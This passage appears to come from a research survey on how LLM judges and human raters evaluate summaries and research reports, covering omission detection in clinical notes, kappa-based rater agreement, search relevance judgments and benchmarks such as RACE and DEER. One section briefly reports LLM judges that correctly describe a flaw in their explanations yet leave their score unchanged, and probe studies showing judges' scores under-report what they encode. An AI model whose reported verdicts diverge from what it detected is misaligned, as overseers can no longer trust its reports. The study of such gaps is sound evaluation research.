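The fact-by-fact system is the weakest in the table at detecting false content, because an invented statement does not reduce the number of facts covered. Anyone using it would need a separate fact-checker.

The system may do well because it repeats the procedure that created the test. The researchers reply that a crude version, with different prompts and a different model listing the facts, scored 0.80 on the same held-out pairs. This addresses the concern that the prompts or models were too alike, but every omission in the test is still one discrete item from a list, the kind a list is best at finding. One of the authors, a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the system and the best whole-note judge disagreed, without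 knowing which had given which answer, and agreed with the system every time.

### What happens to a hundred notes

Suppose 30 of 100 notes lack an important fact. The fact-by-fact system, with a detection rate of 24.6% and a false alarm rate of 2.7%, would raise about 7 correct flags and 2 wrong ones. The single prompt, with rates of 36.9% and 6.2%, would raise about 11 correct flags and 4 wrong ones. A clinician could reasonably trust most of these flags. But the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a note is complete, since the first method misses about 23 of the 30 flawed notes and the second misses about 19.

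The rates changed considerably on real notes. Fox and colleagues tried both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. An earlier review had verified an omission in 87 of them. The fact-by-fact system now caught 51.7% of the omissions but flagged 22.4% of the notes in which the review had found nothing. The single prompt caught 85.1% and flagged 44.2%. In the same hundred notes, the system would raise about 16 correct flags and 16 wrong ones, and the prompt about 26 correct and 31 wrong. Some of the "wrong" flags may be right, because the earlier review could have missed omissions too. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% with a false alarm rate of 5.2%, close to its result on the constructed notes. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold on its own notes before relying on either method.

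### When the fact survives somewhere else

Both methods fail when the note still states the missing fact elsewhere. For example, the examination section may no longer record a finding that the doctor's assessment still refers to. The fact-by-fact system flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged 4 (7%), about the same rate as for clean notes.

It is debatable whether these notes omit anything. Fox and colleagues argue that the notes are still defective because the surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built. A reader who goes straight to the examination section will not find it. But in 37 of the 61, it was in the assessment and plan, where someone reading the whole note would see it.

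These notes do state the fact, so it is more accurate to say they misplace it. Without them, the detection rates would be about 31% for the fact-by-fact system and 44% for the single prompt. A misplaced fact can still mislead a hurried reader. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, but they have not yet tested this.

### Do people miss omissions too?

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and had physicians review the drafts. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average.

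The physicians did poorly at detecting both false statements and omissions, and were not notably worse at omissions. Their detection rate for omissions was similar to that of the two repaired methods on constructed notes. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the gap between the automated methods' results on the two kinds of error may be due as much to their skill at catching false statements as to any particular difficulty with omissions.

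People catch more omissions with the source in front of them. Fox and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians reading alongside the source found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words in reports, an easier task because the surrounding sentence often makes it clear that a word is missing.

Members of the public showed the opposite pattern to LLM judges. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, and in each one online workers rated answers to ten queries. The first experiment varied whether the answer was factually correct and whether it cited a valid source. One false answer recommended a Spanish region for its Malbec wine, which the region doesn't produce. The second experiment varied how many viewpoints the answer covered and how evenly it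 covered them. One answer mentioned President Nixon's domestic achievements but focused almost entirely on the Watergate scandal.

The workers did not recognise the factual errors, and a missing or invalid source did not lower their confidence. They more easily noticed missing or unbalanced viewpoints. The researchers had expected them to miss both kinds of flaw, and had deliberately made the flaws easy to spot. The two experiments used different queries and rating questions, so they don't measure the difference precisely.

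The workers' results make sense given the information they had. Most people don't know where Malbec grows, and a confident-sounding answer gives them no reason to check. But they do know that a president's record has more than one side, and the Nixon answer was visibly lopsided. The LLM judges in the clinical study could compare each statement with the transcript, but their instructions didn't list what a good note of that consultation should contain.

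It seems likely that all kinds of reviewers have this difficulty, and that the size and direction of the gap depend on what the reviewer knows and has at hand. Reviewers can look only for things that come to mind. An experienced doctor may routinely ask about allergies, medication and follow-up, and these questions work like a short version of the fact list. Fox and colleagues did not give the same pairs of notes to clinicians and LLM judges, which a fair comparison would require.

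### Noticing an omission without reporting it

An LLM judge that passes a flawed summary may have missed the omission, or it may have detected it without lowering the score. In a study of errors in general, Doddapaneni and colleagues saw judges correctly describe what was wrong with an answer in their explanations but leave the score unchanged.

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap inside the models. They had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score 1,600 news summaries on four qualities, and recorded each model's internal activity just before it gave a score. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict expert ratings from that activity. If the probe agrees with the experts more closely than the model's score does, the model had useful information that its score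 did not reflect.

The probes agreed with the experts more closely than the judges' scores did in seven of eight comparisons. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' fluency scores were worse than chance, at −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5, while the probes reached 0.56 and 0.60. The quality closest to omission is relevance, meaning whether a summary keeps the important content. On relevance, the judges' scores reached 0.48 and 0.52, and the probes reached 0.54 and 0.59. Both gains were within two standard deviations, so they may be due to chance. The probes had also learned from expert ratings, which the judges had not.

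This evidence suggests that the judges detect little about whether a summary kept the important content beyond what their scores reflect. This fits the view that judges mostly miss omissions. On LLMBar's adjacent questions, by contrast, a few general rules removed many of GPT-4's errors, so GPT-4 could probably already detect the problem. The comparison is loose because the news summaries came from older systems and a relevance rating does not isolate omissions.

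### A missing fact and a missing point

A summary can omit a fact and still convey the main point. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise note may properly leave out things the transcript establishes. When their system flagged notes that lacked either a critical or a supporting fact, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes. A cruder version, which checked about 62 facts per consultation without grading their importance, flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

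Somebody therefore also has to decide which of the listed facts matter, because that separates a harmless omission from an error of framing. In the fact-by-fact system, a model assigned the grades using a written severity rubric. The physician author reviewed ten facts that had triggered a flag. All ten seemed clinically important, but only one seemed critical on a first, blind reading. After seeing more of the context, the physician accepted six as critical.

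Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, a Stanford study of hospital summaries, treat importance and coverage as separate problems. They trained a model on 3,500 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would reflect in a summary. The model learned this from summaries that clinicians had written before LLMs were widespread. For a new patient, it picks the K sentences most likely to belong in the summary, and an LLM judge checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one. If S is the set of sentences in the record and B the AI-written summary, the candidate omissions are

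O(B) = TopK(S) ∩ {s in S : cov(s, B) = 0},

where cov(s, B) is 0 when the summary does not reflect sentence s. The researchers set K to 100.

Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries, and ten more per summary from a comparison system in which an LLM, GPT-5-mini, judged importance. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates as meaningful omissions, against 83 of 250 for the comparison system. Both clinicians confirmed 71 of OmitEHR's candidates and 17 of the comparison system's. The two systems used the same method to check coverage, so the difference comes from how they chose what mattered. A larger model might have chosen better than GPT-5-mini.

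These numbers measure how often a flag was right. How many omissions the systems missed is unknown, because nobody searched the full records for them. The clinicians also saw no decoys, such as facts already in the summary, so it is unclear how readily they would have confirmed any plausible candidate.

OmitEHR learns what clinicians usually put in a hospital summary, so it is more useful to a reader who wants the usual information than to one whose decision depends on something unusual. Lin and colleagues propose also giving the model the reader's specialty and clinical question. The same limit would apply to the Halden report. A model trained on old contract reviews might learn that price clauses matter and so flag the missing clause 9. It would be less likely to flag two late deliveries in two years of records, because those matter only to a company whose packing line they stopped.

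Even a perfect list of critical facts would not guarantee that a report makes its point. Suppose the Halden report had reproduced clause 9 in an appendix and listed the late deliveries in a table of several hundred shipments. A fact-by-fact check would find both facts, even though the report never connected them to the decision to renew.

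## How far raters agree on what is relevant

Checking a report for omissions requires someone to decide which facts matter, and people may decide differently. If two graders disagree over whether a report leaves out something important, a judge's detection rate and false alarm rate will depend on which grader the researchers treat as correct.

### Kappa when errors are rare

Let p_o be the share of outputs on which two raters agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them flags an output. Then

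κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters check 100 reports for framing errors and agree on 90 of them. If each rater flags 10 reports, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Only five of each rater's 10 flags are on reports the other also flagged. If each rater flags 50 reports, chance agreement is 0.50, kappa is 0.80, and 45 of each rater's 50 flags are shared.

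Kappa tends to be lower for rare errors, even when the raters are equally careful. If framing errors are rarer than false statements in a set of outputs, that alone will probably make kappa lower for framing.

This formula is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters. *CADS* (2024), a review of research on summarizing dialogue, lists two other established measures, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups and Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha can also count scores of 7 and 8 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 8. All three measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, but values from different measures are only roughly comparable.

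### Relevance and factual consistency in the same studies

Several studies of summaries report how far raters agree on both relevance and factual consistency (whether the source supports what the summary says). Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TOFUEVAL*, had professional linguistic annotators judge summaries that language models wrote about single topics in broadcast interviews and city council meetings. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected ratings of news summaries from experts and crowd workers, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) gives the agreement on each quality separately. Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, had three annotators judge 408 summaries of scientific papers and government reports.

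| Study and raters | Relevance | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, interviews | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Tang and colleagues, council meetings | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Fabbri and colleagues, experts | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Fabbri and colleagues, crowd workers | 0.48–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Koh and colleagues, three annotators | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The agreement figure for relevance is clearly the lower one in the rows for the interviews and the SummEval experts, but not in the other rows, so relevance is not always harder to agree on.

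The interview result is weaker evidence than it looks that raters agree less about relevance than about facts. Raters first scored relevance from 1 to 5, and their scores were still not close after several rounds of feedback. Tang and colleagues then merged scores of 1 and 2 into one group and 3 to 5 into another, so a summary that was half off topic counted as relevant. Most summaries did count as relevant, and average relevance for the interviews was between 0.84 and 0.91 depending on the model. If about 88% were relevant, a kappa of 0.25 corresponds to raw agreement of about 85%. For factual consistency, if raters flagged between 20% and 25% of sentences, a kappa of 0.42 corresponds to about 80%. By this rough arithmetic, raters agreed about relevance at least as often as about facts, and kappa was lower for relevance because few summaries were off topic.

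Raters also confused the two judgments. Tang and colleagues read the raters' written explanations and found that many disagreements about facts arose because raters had marked a sentence as factually wrong when the summary was incomplete or the sentence was off topic. Some of the disagreement recorded under factual consistency was therefore about framing. The researchers could remove these mistaken marks because raters had explained each one, but they had not asked raters to explain their relevance scores.

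The experts in SummEval provide the best evidence for a real gap, at 0.40 against 0.80. A second round of rating brought their overall agreement to 0.71, but relevance and coherence remained the most disputed qualities. The crowd workers agreed with each other about equally on every quality but hardly agreed with the experts on any, and the highest figure between the two groups was 0.247. One summary, published with an article about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ended with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. The experts rated its relevance 2.3 out of 5 on average, and the crowd workers rated it 4.4.

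Studies often report no agreement figure for whether a summary omits something important, the judgment closest to spotting a missing decisive point. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read recently published books to check AI-written summaries of them. Two readers checked the same 115 claims about two of the books and agreed on 91.3%, with a kappa of 0.62. (Kappa is lower because, again, errors were rare.) Only one reader per book commented freely on the choice of content. Depending on the model, these readers complained of omissions in 52% to 85% of summaries, but it is unknown whether a second reader would have noted the same ones. Second readers were hard to find, and annotating each book took about ten hours and cost at least $200.

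Tang and colleagues also relied on one person per topic to judge completeness, because they found it impractical to merge several people's lists of key points. The relevance scores in their study measure how much of a summary is off topic, so a summary could get full marks for relevance while leaving out what its reader needed.

### When somebody fixes the standard first

The annotators in the study by Koh and colleagues agreed slightly more on relevance than on facts, probably because they did not have to decide what was important. They broke the summary that came with each document into main ideas and scored the AI-written summary by the percentage of those ideas it contained. The researchers used the accompanying summary as the standard because they reasoned that authors are arguably the best people to summarize their own work. As in the fact-by-fact check of clinical notes, the annotators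 only had to look for each item in turn.

The drawback is that the standard suits only a reader who wants to know what the author wanted to say. For example, Halden's own summary of its contract might well leave out clause 9.

A written rubric is another way to set the standard. Fox and colleagues needed to grade facts by importance for their test of clinical omissions. Two language models without written criteria agreed at a kappa of 0.18 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.31), while two models with a written rubric reached 0.66. The rubric very likely helped, but the models and the number of facts also changed. The models without a rubric were successive generations of one family and graded 171 facts, while those with a rubric came from different families and graded 683.

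In another comparison, the same model family graded with and without the rubric. The two sets of grades agreed at a kappa of only 0.39, and the grades with the rubric were more severe. The rubric evidently changed what the models considered important, as well as making them more consistent with each other. Higher agreement doesn't show whether the stricter grades are better. Two clinicians, one of them a study author, later applied the rubric to separate sets of findings. They matched the earlier grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. This suggests the rubric is worded clearly enough for people to apply, but because both clinicians were following it, their grades could not test whether its criteria are the right ones.

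### One missing provision, three marks

A study of the Thai bar examination shows how far qualified people can differ over a single decisive point. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 essay answers. Every grader used the same question, official grading regulation and model answer.

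One question concerned a company's liability to outsiders who had dealt with it in good faith. A candidate correctly concluded that a seller could demand payment from the company for refrigerators. The candidate touched on good faith but did not cite section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the decisive provision in the model answer. The examiners gave this answer 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. The three AI models the researchers studied most closely, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5.

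Under the grading regulation, a correct conclusion gets 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 or 6 if it is acceptable, and 7 or 8 if it is good. The regulation has no rule for reasoning that omits a decisive citation. The examiner who gave 1 thought the omission made the reasoning unusable. The other two thought the candidate had covered the substance of the provision without naming it.

All three models' explanations of their marks mentioned the missing section, both for this answer and for two others with the same gap. The marks differed only because the models gave the omission different weight, so better detection would not have brought them together. Each weighting is defensible, because a client deciding whether to sue mainly needs the right conclusion, while a body that licenses lawyers may want to see that a candidate can find the provision behind it.

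The strict examiner disagreed with the others mostly on the three answers with this gap, giving them 1, 1 and 2 where the others gave between 6 and 8. Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.73 and 0.79, so nearly all of the difference came from one point that the regulation did not address.

On the disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models gave scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three gave scores between that range and the strict examiner's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner on average, and it gave one of the three answers 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that developers often choose an LLM judge for its agreement with a panel of people. Here that method would favour the majority's reading, and the high agreement would hide that a qualified examiner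 had rejected these answers.

Averaging the examiners' marks would not settle the matter either. The average of 1, 7 and 8 is 5.3, which is close to the three models' marks but falls in the "acceptable" category for reasoning, which none of the examiners chose for this answer.

The study has only 15 answers. The 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, and the evidence for the split comes from three answers to one question. The study is good evidence that experts sometimes split this way, but it is too small to show much about how often they do.

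### Relevance judgments in search

Researchers who evaluate search systems have studied disagreement about relevance longer than anyone else in this field. They compare systems on a test collection, a set of documents, queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Usually one person makes all the judgments for a query, so another person's judgments might change which system scores best.

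In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) compared assessors' relevance judgments on collections from TREC, a series of workshops on search evaluation. Additional assessors rejudged documents, and Voorhees ranked the competing search systems again using the new judgments. The assessors differed substantially, but the rankings barely changed.

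A common measure of similarity between two rankings is Kendall's tau. If C pairs of systems appear in the same order in both rankings and D pairs appear in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) report an overlap between assessors of 0.36 in the original study, where 1 would mean identical judgments, and a tau of 0.89, which means that about 94% of pairs of systems kept their order. They repeated the experiment on a 2019 collection with short passages, four grades of relevance and no description of what the searcher wanted. Eight researchers in the field acted as assessors, two for each query. Overlap fell to 0.15, but tau was 0.90.

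Averaging explains most of this. Suppose a system finds a relevant document for a share q of queries, and a judge gives the wrong verdict at random on a share e of them. The system's expected score is

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q.

If a judge gets a random 20% of verdicts wrong, a system that succeeds on 60% of queries scores 56% on average, and one that succeeds on 50% scores 50%. The gap shrinks, but the better system stays ahead, and the random errors cancel out with enough queries. Two such judges would still agree on only 68% of verdicts, a kappa of about 0.36 if half of the documents are relevant.

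The argument assumes that e is the same for every system. It fails when a judge's errors favour one system over another, for instance because the judge likes its style. Parry and colleagues found that systems built on language models, or trained to imitate them, changed position the most, and some GPT-4o versions fell significantly. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of a Brazilian Portuguese collection, one person's judgments moved the third-ranked system to ninth place. That person had judged 99 fewer query-document pairs than the reference set contained, which may partly explain the drop.

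Relevance labels from language models follow a similar pattern. *TRUE* (2025) reports kappas of roughly 0.20 to 0.45 between a model's labels and people's, with higher values when the researchers merged neighbouring grades. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites work in which rankings based on automatic labels still correlated with those based on human labels, with a tau of 0.8 or more. It also cites the objection that models miss distinctions in relevance that people make. According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), a large comparison by Upadhyay and colleagues found that system rankings correlated highly overall, but less so on individual topics.

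A developer choosing between two report-writing systems can therefore learn a good deal from raters who often disagree, provided they rate enough reports and don't share a bias towards one system. The manager has only the Halden report, so can't average ratings across reports.

### Noise and differences of purpose

Some disagreement is noise. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid crowd workers to mark errors in short AI-written descriptions of hotels. They also planted errors, including a Dubai hotel with "wonderful views across the Hudson River", to check that the workers were paying attention. Only 24% passed. Specialists examined a sample of the passages that workers had marked as errors and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that workers marked statements they could not quickly find in the hotel's description. Differences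 in purpose could not explain this, and more raters or more careful ones would help.

Judgments of importance are noisy too. When Tang and colleagues tried asking annotators to rate the completeness of summaries from 1 to 5, the annotators' idea of what a summary should include shifted with the summaries they had just read. Having them write down the key points first reduced this shift.

In other cases raters are answering different questions. One query in the study by Parry and colleagues was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One annotator imagined someone whose sibling had cerebral palsy and who wanted to know what to expect. Another imagined a reader with medical knowledge who needed only the specific types connected with the condition, and rejected almost every passage. Agreement on this query was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.06. Neither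 annotator was careless. A passage with an average grade might suit neither of the searchers they imagined.

Stating the purpose should help in such cases, as it did when Malaviya and colleagues gave evaluators a background for the person asking, but it may not be enough. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", both annotators thought the searcher wanted a distance or a travel time, but kappa was only 0.08. They disagreed about passages that only partly met this need, such as those that placed the airport near Paris without giving a distance. Parry and colleagues later gave annotators fixed descriptions of the searcher's purpose for three queries. They concluded that ambiguity in the query still accounted for most of the disagreement, though three queries are too few to settle the question.

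One way to tell noise from a difference in standards is to have raters judge some of the same material twice. A rater who reverses earlier verdicts is adding noise. In Kim and colleagues' study, 46 claims appeared in equivalent form in the first and last summaries a reader checked, and the reader gave each claim the same label both times. The strict Thai examiner did not grade the same answer twice, but gave nearly the same mark each time the same omission appeared, which also suggests a settled standard. When raters are consistent with themselves but differ from each other, asking what each of them thinks the output is for makes more sense than collecting more ratings.

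### Agreement on the wrong standard

Kappa measures only how much raters agree with each other, so it cannot detect a mistake they all make. Suppose two graders read 100 market reports like the one on Halden, and both believe a good report is accurate and full of data. They flag the same ten for thin data and pass the other ninety. Kappa is 1, even if all 100 reports fail to answer the question the manager asked. If the graders pass all 100, observed and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is 0/0 and undefined.

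A milder version of this may have occurred in SummEval. The crowd workers agreed with each other on relevance somewhat more than the experts did (about 0.5 versus 0.4), so a developer choosing raters by agreement alone would have chosen the crowd workers. The experts could also be wrong, but their judgment of the Falcao summary is easier to defend, because an advertisement for other articles gives the reader no information about the article being summarized.

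Systems can also come to fit one group's standard too closely. Parry and colleagues scored their annotators against the original 2019 judgments, as if the annotators were search systems. They reached 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the best search systems reach 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 might have learned the original assessors' preferences, and users with other purposes might not find it any better. The same could happen to an LLM judge that developers tune to a panel's scores. The developers would need evidence from outside the panel, such as the verdicts of the people who asked for the reports, to check whether its standard is the right one.

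## What judges look at when they grade research reports

A summary can be checked against its source, but a long research report usually has no single correct version to check against. Two specialists given the same question might choose and arrange their material differently and both write good reports. Graders therefore have to decide which qualities to look at, and if they choose the wrong ones, they may pass a report that never answers the question.

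### How RACE scores a report

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, had experienced specialists write 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Their grading method, RACE, uses an LLM judge and works as follows:

1. The judge reads the task and divides a total weight of 1 among four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE averages the results.
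2. For each dimension, the judge writes criteria suited to the task and gives each one a weight.
3. The judge reads the report beside a reference report on the same task and marks both from 0 to 10 on every criterion.
4. The weights turn these marks into one overall mark for each report.
5. The final score compares the two marks:

score = 100 × S_target / (S_target + S_reference).

A report as good as the reference scores 50. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that read one report at a time tended to give every report a high mark. RACE does not look up facts, but a separate method checks whether the web pages a report cites support its statements.

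The reference reports came from Google's Gemini research tool in April 2025, and developers still use them. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluation from that September, which used the same references and a newer judge, GPT-5.5. The formula has a weakness when the reference and the report being graded both answer a related question instead of the one asked. Both get low marks on the relevant criteria, but the score still comes out near 50.

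### The weight on answering the question

RACE counts whether a report "directly answers questions" as part of instruction following, along with whether it stays on topic. The judge sets new weights for every task. In the sample task included in the judge's instructions, which is to analyse whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars, instruction following gets a weight of 0.20, insight 0.35, comprehensiveness 0.30 and readability 0.15.

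With such weights, a report can miss the question and still win. Here are some invented marks for the Halden market report and for half a page that advises against renewal because of the late deliveries:

| Report | Comprehensiveness (0.30) | Insight (0.35) | Instruction following (0.20) | Readability (0.15) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market report | 9 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Half page of advice | 3 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 6.2 |

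The real method is probably stricter than this, because the judge writes criteria specific to the task. For a question about renewal, comprehensiveness might include the supplier's delivery record, and the market report would lose marks there too. But the judge writes the criteria from the request alone, so none of them could mention clause 9.

Instruction following also did little to separate the systems that Du and colleagues tested. Gemini's research tool scored 48.9 overall, and GPT-4.1 mini with web search scored 30.3. They were 27.8 points apart on insight and 22.5 on comprehensiveness, but only 9.5 on instruction following. With the sample weights, instruction following would account for roughly a tenth of the overall gap. Perhaps even weak systems usually answer the question, or perhaps the judge has trouble telling when they don't.

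Changing the weights might not help much. Du and colleagues asked three experts to score four reports on each of 50 tasks, and RACE agreed with the experts' average preference in 71.3% of pairs with the weights and 71.1% without them. A likely reason is that the judge's marks on the four dimensions rise and fall together, so reweighting them seldom changes which report scores higher. Removing the reference report lowered agreement more, to 66.6%.

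The experts agreed with each other in 68.4% of pairs, so RACE predicts expert preferences about as well as another expert would. That makes RACE useful for ranking systems, but its agreement with experts doesn't show how much attention they or the judge paid to whether a report answered the question.

### Judges without a rubric

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, tested judges that receive a request and reports but no rubric. They collected reports from 19 families of AI systems on tasks from DeepResearch Bench and from ResearcherBench, a set of questions about AI research. They decided which report was better by each collection's own grading method. DeepResearch Bench uses RACE, and ResearcherBench uses the weighted share of expert-written points that a report covers.

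They then built 331 comparisons, made up of 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four. The reports in each group differed in length by no more than 10%, so a judge could not succeed or fail simply by preferring the longest. The researchers also dropped groups with a wide gap in scores, which would have been too easy. Three annotators, all with a PhD or studying for one, ranked the reports in each group. Their initial agreement was 63%, and discussion raised it to about 85%. The researchers left out groups on which the annotators could not reach a consensus.

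The table gives the percentage of groups in which each grader picked the best report. Guessing would give 50%, 33% and 25%.

| Grader | Two reports | Three reports | Four reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9 | 91.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 80.6 | 83.3 | 87.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 87.5 | 79.7 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | 66.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
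| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The first four graders are LLM judges and the last two are reward models. Skywork's model scored almost perfectly on the off-target answers in RewardBench 2 but only 68.1% on pairs of research reports. A model that can recognise an answer to a slightly different question can evidently still misjudge two long reports that are both broadly on topic.

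Some judges may have had an advantage. GPT-4.1 had helped score some of the reports at an early stage. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best average, is a smaller relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that applied RACE. Liu and colleagues reply that neither of the two main scoring models was among those tested, and that people checked the results. All of these judges are also well behind current models.

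When the judges scored each report separately, their accuracy fell by an average of 24.8 points for pairs, 26.0 for groups of three and 28.4 for groups of four. Qwen3 without extended reasoning scored 52.5% on pairs, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 16.6% on groups of four, which is worse than guessing. The judges gave many reports 80 or 85 out of 100, and a tie for first place counted as an error. Much of the loss may therefore come from tied scores rather than from judges preferring the worse report.

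### What the wrong judgments had in common

To find out why judges failed, Liu and colleagues studied 52 wrong judgments by Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judgments came from 20 difficult comparisons.

| What went wrong | Judgments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The judge relied on features unrelated to the core rubric | 33 | 63.5% |
| The judge lacked or misunderstood background knowledge | 4 | 7.7% |
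| The judge overlooked missing or invented sources | 4 | 7.7% |
| The judge took length or structure for quality | 4 | 7.7% |
| Other (the judge gave no reasoning) | 7 | 13.5% |

The smaller categories contain some plain mistakes. Qwen3 marked a Chinese film's box-office takings as made up because it misread the Chinese unit for a hundred million as a billion, but it did not flag the same figure in the other report. Gemini rated a report with no references higher because it contained details such as a "60.82% power reduction", even though Gemini flagged the citations as possibly fake. DeepSeek-V3 rated a report higher for its diagrams, code and headings. That report was about four times as long as its rival, which seems to conflict with the 10% limit on length differences.

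The researchers also had a language model classify every wrong judgment by the three judges. It put 61.5% in the largest category, and it matched the manual labels, where those existed, about 87% of the time. The high share is therefore not limited to the 20 comparisons. The smaller shares vary by subject. Gaps in knowledge and overlooked sources together made up over 30% of errors on the AI research questions and under 10% on DeepResearch Bench.

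The classifier first checks whether the judge's statements about the reports are true. If they are, and the judge had no gap in knowledge, the classifier generally puts the judgment in the largest category. So in most of these cases, the judge described the reports correctly but gave weight to something that the rubric did not.

### Were the judges wrong?

Liu and colleagues illustrate the largest category with a question about improving small language models. It concerns two methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The rubric lists nine points with a total weight of 18. A report by GPT-4o covers points worth 10, for a score of 0.556, and one by Perplexity covers points worth 6, for a score of 0.333. All three judges preferred the Perplexity report.

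The judges had reasons to prefer the Perplexity report. It cites 32 different sources, including recent papers, and describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised a score on a mathematics test from 63% to 80% for $42. The GPT-4o report offers mostly theory, and its 21 references lead back to one distilled model and a blog. However, three of the rubric's items, worth 6 of the 18 points, require an explanation of why distillation works better than reinforcement learning. The GPT-4o report covers all three, while the Perplexity report covers none.

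Without those three points, the GPT-4o report would score 4/12, or 0.33, and the Perplexity report would score 6/12, or 0.50. Which report is better therefore depends on whether the superiority of distillation is the decisive point. If the person asking had to choose a method and distillation really is better, the judges overlooked what mattered most. If the person wanted to know what reinforcement learning can achieve in a small model, the Perplexity report is more useful. The rubric also largely presupposes one answer to the debate, so a report that argued well for the other side would lose marks.

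The human check does not settle this, because the annotators ranked the reports with the rubric in front of them. The choice of cases is also a problem, because Liu and colleagues picked comparisons in which at least two of the three judges had disagreed with the official answer. The 20 comparisons produced 52 wrong judgments, so all three judges must have disagreed with the official answer in at least 12. Judges from different companies can share a bias, but their agreement could also mean that the official answer is doubtful.

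The comparisons scored with RACE raise a similar doubt. The researchers kept a comparison if at least three of the four dimension scores ranked the two reports in the same order as the overall score. A report could therefore count as better despite a lower score on instruction following, and a judge that preferred the other, more direct report would be marked wrong. How often this happened is unknown.

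The 63.5% is good evidence that judges without a rubric apply different standards from the people who wrote it. It is much weaker evidence that these judges overlook errors of framing, since some of their choices may have been reasonable. A better test would be to ask the people who posed the questions, before they see any rubric, which report helped them more.

### Presence, quality and usefulness

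*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) grades a report's coverage separately from its quality. The benchmark has 50 tasks, which specialists adapted from an existing set of very difficult exam questions. An LLM judge marks every report from 1 to 10 on each item of a fixed 101-item rubric. The 66 coverage items check that required elements are present wherever the report needs them, and the 35 quality items check how well the report handles them.

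The rubric groups the items under 46 criteria. Where a criterion has both kinds of item, its score is the average of the two results:

S = (S_coverage + S_quality) / 2.

Having more items therefore doesn't automatically give coverage more weight. A report that covers everything requested, but only superficially, might get 9 for coverage and 3 for quality, for a criterion score of 6.

DEER also has a dimension called request fulfilment, with three parts. Completeness measures whether the report covers everything the request states or implies. Scope measures whether the report makes clear what it includes, excludes and assumes. Helpfulness measures whether the report gives the user something specific and practical enough to act on. This part comes closest to measuring whether the Halden report helps the manager decide.

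But helpfulness has little effect on the overall score, which is the plain average of seven dimensions. Helpfulness is one third of one dimension, or 1/21 of the overall score. If the Halden report's helpfulness mark fell from 8 to 1, its overall score would drop by only a third of a point out of 10. Anyone who wants to catch such a report would have to look at the helpfulness mark itself.

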